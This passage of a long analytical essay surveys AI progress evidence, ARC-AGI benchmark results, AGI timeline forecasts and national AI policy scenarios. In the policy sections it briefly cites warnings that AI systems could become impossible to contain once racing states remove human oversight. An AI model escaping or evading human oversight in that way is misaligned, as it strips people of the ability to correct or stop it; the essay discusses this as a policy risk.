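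The most striking recent evidence comes from mathematics. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and that important results began to arrive once it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. In November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He describes a proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic had shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The report is second-hand, but if mathematicians confirm it, it will be very hard to argue that these systems only recombine what they have read.

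Design work has shown a similar shift. Earlier in 2026, Pachocki trusted AI to run experiments but wouldn't "let it take the reins and design the whole thing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. By November, he said, AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models. He has an obvious interest in this account, but his forecasts have done well so far. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, he called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised very large improvements in the medium term, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reported. OpenAI's error figures kept falling after that.

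The argument from past barriers has two weaknesses. First, its supporters say more about the barriers that fell than about those that remain. Most of the successes are in language, programming and mathematics, where data are plentiful or a machine can check the answer, while household robots still fail at most tasks. Second, it is unclear what counts as "modest changes". The technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes the move to inference compute as a new paradigm rather than a continuation of earlier scaling, which would mean the sceptics of 2024 were right that the old method needed replacing. They were wrong on Amodei's account, because the replacement came quickly and built on the old models. The two sides agree on what happened but disagree about whether the next missing piece will be as easy to find.

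### The ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, the area where many critics think present methods are weakest. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, runs the tests and checks the results.

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts, and the average participant solved about 60%.

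ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. Players receive no instructions, so they have to discover what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and plan their moves. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people can solve all of the games. Scoring compares the number of actions a person needs with the number a system needs and squares the ratio, so a system that wins with twice as many actions earns 25%.

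| Test | Date | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Best at launch | Below 5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
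| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

Within a year of each test's launch, developers' systems had outscored the average person on ARC-AGI-2 and closed most of the gap to human efficiency on ARC-AGI-3. Critics could once cite either test as proof that language models can't handle new problems. The results are strong evidence against the claim that present methods have stopped working.

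It is weaker evidence that models now learn as people do. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 used the test's colour code without being told it, so the model had probably seen much similar material in training, which a person does not need. Developers can also generate any number of practice games once they know the format of ARC-AGI-3, although ARC Prize withholds the games used for the verified scores.

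GPT-6 Astra received its two scores on the same day, from two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It shows the model each screen, passes on its moves, and decides how much of the earlier play the model can still see. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models, and ARC Prize uses this score for comparisons. It scored higher with the other harness, which includes features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time. ARC Prize published both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The Next Web objected in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) that OpenAI's claim to have saturated the test rests on the higher score.

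Squaring the ratio may make the difference look larger than it is. A system would score about 63% if it won every game using 26% more actions than people, or if it played 63% of the games perfectly and failed the rest.

The 62.7% figure is the right one for tracking progress between models, since a change of harness would otherwise look like a change in the model. To see what existing AI can do with suitable software, 99.9% is more informative. The gap suggests that much of what the model lacked in these games was a good way to keep track of what it had already learned, and that engineers could supply this without a new kind of network. Marcus could reply that the added software is the kind of component he has been asking for.

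Keeping good notes during a game is still much less than what Karpathy means by learning from experience. The games are short and exist only on a screen, and playing them does not change the model's weights. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has reached general intelligence. A test closer to the critics' concern would keep a model in one job for months, then measure whether it needed less help than a fresh copy given the same notes.

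## What do forecasters expect, and how well have they done?

Recent forecasts of when AI will match people at most intellectual work range from 2027 to the end of the century. Much of this spread arises because forecasters use similar words for very different events. The rest is real disagreement, which their track records don't resolve. Most groups have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, while the best-known forecasters of very fast progress have moved their dates later and then earlier again.

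### The main forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May. Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They also estimated the year in which this would happen if it does. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It may cost at most five times as much as the human labour.

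The median expert put the chance at 80%. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. An expert who held all these median views would put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

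The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. It invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The survey probably underrepresents staff at frontier companies, which now publish less in these venues, and the answers predate GPT-5.

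The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the small group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company would rather have such a system and no human researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development very much, although Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September.

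| Respondents | When they answered | Event | Even chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
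| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

### How much depends on the definition

The first two rows of the table come from the same survey, but their dates are 56 years apart. AI Impacts defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was larger in the 2023 round, with median dates of 2047 and 2116, according to Korzekwa and others at AI Impacts. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain the difference.

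Small changes in a question's wording can therefore shift the answer by more than most groups of forecasters differ from one another. This makes the eight-year gap between the researchers' forecast of 2042 and the expert panel's forecast of 2050 hard to interpret.

The AI Futures Project also forecasts much narrower milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes an "automated coder", which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Such a system might be unable to run a clinic or argue a case in court, so forecasts of an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050 could both be accurate.

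Forecasters disagree mainly about how long it will take to get from an automated coder to AGI. The AI Futures Project expects AI researchers to speed up research so much that the remaining abilities follow quickly. Someone who doubts that this feedback is strong enough, or who expects medicine and law to need slower kinds of learning, could accept an early date for the automated coder and still expect AGI decades later.

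With a loose enough definition, AGI may already exist. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that matches or exceeds a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% said it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll is too small to support firm conclusions about the profession, but it shows how little the term "AGI" means without a definition.

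Forecasting what panellists will say is also different from forecasting AI progress. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 30% chance and thinks nearly everyone would recognise it. This expert should answer close to zero when asked for the most likely share of panellists who will report rapid progress, because the expert thinks it probably won't happen. Critics pointed out that the Forecasting Research Institute had confused these two kinds of forecast in an earlier report, and the institute corrected it (see the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*). The 2026 AGI question does ask for a probability, but its date could still be later than AGI's arrival if panellists are slow to agree that it has arrived.

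### How forecasters arrive at a date

The simplest method is to extend a trend until it reaches a threshold. In August, the AI Futures Project did this with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months remaining = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which the automated coder exists, and d is the doubling time in months. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated u at 2, U at 20 and d at five months. The formula then gives 21 months, or spring 2028.

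All three numbers are uncertain. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value for today's uplift, and starting from there would move the date to 2030. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move the date to late 2027. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model said in October that they were about 12 times as productive. If that were their coding uplift, the automated coder would be four months away. Infobae reports that METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. One person's gain also doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

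The AI Futures Project also extrapolated time horizons and company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this reassuring, but the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

Expert surveys don't need a formula, and respondents can consider things that nobody has measured. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. It also notes that experts have no track record on AGI itself, so nobody can check whether their probabilities are well calibrated.

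A survey's median also doesn't show how widely experts disagree or how unsure each one is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and a quarter gave 30% or less.

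AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that researchers then have to fit a continuous curve to each respondent's answers and merge the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Suppose one respondent is certain that a milestone will come in 2040 and another is certain of 2090. Averaging their dates gives 2065, but averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance of 2040, a 50% chance of 2090 and no chance of 2065.

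Models of research feedback are meant to account for the possibility that AI may speed up its own development, which trend lines leave out. The AI Futures Project's model did badly in its latest test. Anthropic's pace had risen to 1.9 times its earlier level, and METR attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. Because 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Even the most aggressive version of the model, made less than three months earlier, had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%.

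Lifland and colleagues then kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, which moved the median date for a superhuman AI researcher to February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group tried to find out why the original model had failed, but reached no firm conclusion.

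Most of these new dates depend on data from one company. METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it were 1.3 times, and the same 80% share were due to AI, AI's part would be only about 1.24 times. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

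Even people who take METR's findings seriously disagree about the dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Assuming no slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems did so in July 2025. One such miss could be chance, but forecasters in later surveys also underestimated progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026. The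 institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that benchmark results had outpaced most of the panel's near-term expectations.

In spring 2026, the panel's experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, less than the four hours Naam gives for this model.

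The same experts expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would reach eight hours in late 2026. For the experts' date to be right, the doubling time would have to lengthen to about three years. The experts' forecast therefore looks too slow unless a stall is close.

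The Millennium Prize forecast may also have been too slow. If mathematicians confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis reported in November, AI will have helped solve one of the problems 14 years before the panel's deadline.

In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier each time, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If forecasters can predict the direction of their next revision, they should revise now, so these repeated moves suggest that researchers, as a group, have reacted too slowly to evidence. Four surveys with different respondents are not enough to be sure.

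### Forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders have tended to expect progress too soon. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025. AI systems at that point still failed at many ordinary office tasks. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated the pace of progress, experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that what leaders promise in six months takes six to 18 months. Todd says he underestimated progress himself, despite having argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

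AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its survey for 2025 was close on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The participants' median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Their accuracy on one year's benchmarks gives that date some support, though it was much harder to predict.

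The record of *AI 2027* is mixed. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication in April 2025, the group already expected progress to take longer. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to around 2030, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported. In April 2026 he moved his date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November the whole group moved its forecast for the superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

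The group also compares actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. It estimated early on that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The speed-up that AI gave to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while revenue was at 80%. In August the group raised its estimate to 70–90%. In November it concluded from METR's report that AI's acceleration of research, which had earlier lagged far behind the scenario, was now five months ahead of it.

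Short-term results are a limited test of long-term forecasts. Someone can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about when AGI will arrive, because AI can do much better on tests than in ordinary work. Forecasts of early dates also get tested sooner. Musk's prediction has already failed, but nobody can check a forecast for 2098 for decades, so a list of failed forecasts will overrepresent early dates.

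### Using the forecasts together

Planners need to know how likely AI is to reach a given level while a decision still matters, and a median date doesn't provide that. Suppose a government gives three-quarters weight to the expert panel's median views and one-quarter to the AI Futures Project's. Taking 50% as the middle of the project's range, the government would still get about a 12% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, even if the panel's experts thought that impossible. It would also get about a 30% chance that AGI comes after 2065 or never. These numbers are rough because the two groups define their milestones differently and the project's figure assumes no deliberate slowdown. But neither group's record justifies nearly enough confidence for a government to ignore the other's forecast.

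## Which national policies depend on how AI progresses?

Governments have to decide what to build, sell, share and restrict while planning for AGI to arrive either early or late. A crash programme to build superintelligence makes sense only if superintelligence is attainable, it is hard to copy, and a rival is racing to build it. Selling AI products abroad and releasing models openly become more attractive if progress levels off. Energy, skilled people and alliances are useful in almost any scenario.

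### Three questions and eight worlds

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), Jake Sullivan, the US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, set out these policy choices and argue that confident advice on AI policy usually rests on hidden assumptions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three that became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: artificial general intelligence was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Someone who doubts any of these may need a different policy.

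One of the three questions Sullivan and Feldman ask is whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or AI will remain "bounded and jagged". Bounded means progress reaches limits, at least for a while. Jagged means AI excels at some things, such as mathematics, and struggles with others, such as judgement.

A rival might catch up with a breakthrough by stealing a model's weights, finding a way to train on older chips, or using distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. But catching up is hard if frontier models depend on hardware, data and expertise that a rival can't reproduce.

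One question is whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on using existing AI widely and copying American advances once they appear. Two possible answers to each of the three questions give eight possible worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main task for the United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach and secure the frontier first, and avoid losing control of AI |
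| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Use a large lead responsibly and win other countries' trust |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Prepare defences for a world where many have superintelligence |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences and safeguards |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Sustain a long innovation race and spread AI quickly |
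| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into safe, widely shared benefits |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems before Chinese ones take hold |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

### Four policies that change

The next table follows four policies through these worlds.

| Policy | Superintelligence, hard to copy | Superintelligence, easy to copy | Bounded AI, hard to copy | Bounded AI, easy to copy |
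| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-led push to the frontier | Possible crash programme if China races; otherwise high but ordinary spending | High spending if China races; otherwise some case for holding back | Steady long-term research if China races | Keep pace if China races; otherwise follow the market |
| Exporting AI products | Secure access for allies if China isn't racing | Important if China isn't racing | Push hard if China races; otherwise spread selectively | Central to foreign policy |
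| Open release of models | Keep weights secret | Limit spread to rogue states and armed groups | Keep the most important parts at home | Release or widely license safe versions |
| Agreements on restraint | Worth trying with a racing China, but fragile | More workable, though hard to enforce | None proposed | None proposed |

Sullivan and Feldman reserve a "Manhattan Project 2.0" for World One, which would combine public money, close coordination between the state and companies, and military-style secrecy. The president might also make wider use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence. If rivals could copy each breakthrough quickly, a single national champion would add little security. The United States would still have reason to spend heavily if China were racing, because even a short Chinese lead would leave it exposed.

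Exports matter more in the bounded worlds because many countries' systems would be good enough, and customers would tend to stay with the first one they adopted. Sullivan and Feldman want the Development Finance Corporation, a US agency that invests abroad, to help pay for data centres and networks. They worry that Chinese systems could collect other countries' data and spread propaganda. If superintelligence is within reach, the same exports could give a decisive capability to those who would misuse it, so in that case they favour selling mainly to trusted partners.

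Open release is the hardest of the four policies to reverse. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. The model's country of origin loses little if rivals could have built the same model within months, and the country may gain users and influence. But the release would be a permanent mistake if the weights turned out to be a step towards superintelligence.

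Openness can also be part of a cautious policy. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* assumes that superintelligence is possible and proposes delaying it until 2040. Under this plan, all AI research would be public and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the frontier. Presumably countries would then have less to fear from a rival's secret lead. As a much harsher safeguard, the plan also relies on countries being able to destroy one another's compute.

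Agreements on restraint are most valuable, and most tempting to break, when superintelligence is close and hard to copy. If it were easy to copy, the United States and China would both fear terrorists and rogue states obtaining it, which might make a deal easier. If AI remained bounded, a limit on development would sacrifice new medicines and economic growth to prevent a loss of control that wouldn't have happened anyway. Narrower agreements on biological weapons or cyberattacks could still be worthwhile, since bounded AI can help with both.

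### Policies that hold in most worlds

Electricity is useful in all eight worlds because companies need it to train new models and to run existing ones. If a power station is built for a training run that never happens, it can supply customers' AI agents or a steelworks instead. Skilled people can also be redeployed, so an engineer who might have invented the next training method can help a hospital use current models safely. Allies can help protect the chip supply when catching up is hard, and they are natural customers when it is easy.

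In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), Sullivan proposes making it easier for foreign scientists and engineers to settle in the United States, restoring federal research funding to its high levels of the 1960s, and building more clean energy. He also wants allied governments to coordinate their industrial policies so that one country's investments strengthen the others. He is defending much of what the Biden administration did while he served in it, including its chip controls, which depend more on how AI progresses for their value than his other proposals do.

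The right amount of each investment still depends on how AI progresses. A government that expects six-gigawatt training runs would plan a different electricity grid than a government that expects only wider use of today's models.

The value of securing model weights depends on how quickly a rival could build a similar model itself. Security is essential when a stolen model would save the rival years of work. If the rival can build its own within months, security delays it only by those months, though that may be enough time to repair vulnerable computer systems before attackers have the same tools.

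### Planning for a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their strategy on the broad expectation that AI will be like electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they accept that AI methods may improve quickly. But they expect the effects to arrive slowly, because companies have to develop products, people have to change how they work, and regulators have to be satisfied that high-stakes uses are safe.

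They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They reject nonproliferation, the attempt to restrict powerful AI to a few countries or companies. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that falling costs will let more and more organisations build them. Concentrating AI in a few companies also creates shared weaknesses, like those that let computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

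Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, prefer to counter phishing (the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords) with email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, and refusing every such request would block honest users.

Most of their proposals would help however AI progresses: research on risks, technical expertise in government, early warning systems, mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledge that others, such as encouraging open models and having several competing regulators, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Although their strategy is built on one expected trajectory, they would pursue these riskier proposals cautiously and be ready to change course.

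In a follow-up essay of May 2026, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. He accepted their view of jobs but thought AI's unpredictable dangers justified restricting what companies may release. They answer that nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs require enriched uranium, whereas AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by at most a few months. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly.

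Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because criminals can use a new model without first reorganising a company. Their case therefore depends on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers. In cybersecurity, defenders benefit from full access to their own systems, but hospitals and small public agencies often lack the staff to make use of it. The original essay also excludes military AI, a large omission for anyone using the essay as a national strategy.

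People who reject the forecast can still accept much of the advice. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the policy conclusions may be right because AI is abnormal. On this view, it is especially dangerous to slow defenders when attackers are getting faster.

### Planning for superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 study, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang warn that if AI systems could do all AI research, they might compress a decade of progress into a year. Countries in a race might remove human oversight because it would slow the systems down, and the resulting AI could become impossible to contain.

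The strategy proposed in one study combines deterrence, competitiveness and nonproliferation. Deterrence is based on the idea that no state can safely let a rival monopolise superintelligence. According to the summary of the study in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a state that openly sought such a monopoly would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, possibly by attacking data centres.

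The risk of attack is also an objection to the crash programme that Sullivan and Feldman consider for World One. A Manhattan Project for AI would be hard to hide because its data centres would be enormous, and China's reason to attack them would be strongest as the project neared success. Two governments could therefore agree that superintelligence was close but disagree about a national project because they expected different reactions from their rivals.

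Each strategy would do harm if the other's assumptions about AI progress proved correct. If progress stalled, governments preparing to sabotage one another's data centres would risk a war over a capability that nobody was close to having, and restrictions on models would needlessly concentrate power in a few companies. If superintelligence arrived, spreading capable models widely could leave no way to stop a dangerous project. The strategies conflict most directly over nonproliferation, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a pillar of their strategy and Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

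### Does invention or diffusion decide which powers rise?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's long-run power depends more on how widely it uses important technologies than on whether it invented them. One of his main cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemistry, but American industry was better at spreading new machine-based methods of production, partly because the United States trained many mechanical engineers.

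Electrification shows why a technology can take so long to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research by the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little by itself. The large gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they trained and organised workers.

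Sullivan applies Ding's argument to the Cold War, saying that the United States spread its inventions through its economy while the Soviet Union failed to. The example fits the argument, but the two countries differed in so many other ways that it can't show how much diffusion mattered.

Ding's argument supports spending on workforce training, adoption and exports, especially in a bounded world where several countries can buy or build similar models. But the history behind it can't show that leading the frontier would be unimportant if AI reached superintelligence. Steam engines and electric motors did not design their successors, so a country that invented them a few years late did not fall ever further behind. An AI able to redesign factories might also shorten the long delay that electricity faced before it was widely adopted.

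### What foreign-policy experts expect

In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Jessica Brandt and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, report a survey about the world of 2035. The CFR emailed its members and a network of foreign-policy institutes in other countries. It received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, 237 of which covered every section.

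Respondents were divided over whether other countries and companies would catch up. About 54% expected dozens of states and other organisations to be able to build frontier models, while 46% expected only two or three. Only 10% answered near the middle of the scale. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may have disagreed about whether scaling laws will hold, or understood "diffusion" differently.

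They agreed much more about governance. Over 80% expected little coherence in the world's AI rules. The largest group thought a US–China deal was the most likely route to a binding agreement among many countries. More than 70% thought a binding treaty or a serious accident would make governance more coherent, and 53% thought a US–China conflict would fragment it.

The sample consisted mainly of American foreign-policy professionals. Among those who gave their details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were at least 65 years old. Only 39% rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with the technical side of AI. Answers varied strongly with age, with 61% of people aged 35 to 49 expecting capabilities to stay concentrated, compared with 32% of those 65 or over. Giving the three main age groups equal weight would raise the overall share only from 46% to about 49%, so the division isn't just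 a result of the sample's age.

More than 65% of respondents expected a major open-source release to spread frontier capabilities, and more than 60% expected the nationalisation of a frontier company to concentrate them. A government that chose either policy would change how easily others could catch up, which Sullivan and Feldman's framework treats as one of the unknowns.

### Limits of the eight worlds

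The framework has no dates, so superintelligence belongs to the first four worlds whether it arrives in 2028 or 2045, but only the later date leaves time to build power stations, train engineers and test safeguards. Yes-or-no answers also leave out important middle cases. In the OECD's *progress continues* scenario, AI does a month of professional digital work largely on its own but doesn't become superintelligent. Such AI would be far more disruptive than "bounded" suggests. Sullivan and Feldman accept that each question has intermediate answers and suggest assigning probabilities to them.

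Those probabilities have to reflect how the answers affect one another. Suppose a government puts the chance of superintelligence at 30%, the chance that catching up is hard at 50%, and the chance that China races at 60%. Multiplying the three as if they were independent gives World One a 9% chance. But Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. If the chance that China races is 90% when superintelligence is attainable, World One's chance rises to 13.5%, and that of World Two, the secure American lead, falls from 6% to 1.5%.

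The pace of progress also determines what counts as catching up. If time horizons double every four months, a rival that is eight months behind has a quarter of the leader's horizon. If they double every 16 months, the same delay leaves it with about 71%. Catching up could therefore seem easier just because the frontier had slowed.

Government policy also affects a country's chances of catching up in AI. Anthropic claims that Chinese companies lack compute and have stayed close to the frontier by exploiting gaps in export controls and distilling American models. If so, American policy is part of the reason catching up is difficult. Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from stricter rules, so its claim needs independent support.

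Whether China is racing depends on which contest is meant. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre distinguish at least five contests between the United States and China, including innovation, the use of AI in national security, its use across the economy, and influence over the world's AI market. China could be racing hard in three of these while holding back on frontier training.

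Private companies also complicate government plans. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Frontier companies know more than regulators about what their models can do. Washington can influence their choices, but it can't simply pick a policy from the table and carry it out.

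Most other countries can't lead the frontier and must choose how far to depend on those that do. Segal reports that middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states hope to specialise in part of the AI industry and to benefit from using AI widely. He thinks they may never catch up if frontier models keep requiring enormous investment and begin to improve themselves. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues that rapid progress will frustrate countries' hopes of independence. If progress stalls, their prospects improve, because the models they can afford to buy or build will stay close to the best.

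In CFR's *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby advises European leaders to strengthen companies that the rest of the world already needs, rather than pursue complete independence. These include the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and the British chip designer Arm. Such companies would give Europe some bargaining power whether the next chips were used to train a superintelligence or to run today's models more cheaply.

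## What are the United States, China and other states betting on?

The US government acts as if AI will keep improving and the leading country will gain the most, but it leaves private companies to pay for nearly all the development. China's government concentrates on using AI widely, building robots and making its own chips. Most other countries are betting that they will still be able to get models close to the best.

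Governments rarely say which trajectory they expect, so outsiders have to infer it from their plans, budgets and rules. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers) that neither the United States nor China had properly defined what winning the AI race would mean, largely because people within each country still disagreed about it.

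### What the American government expects

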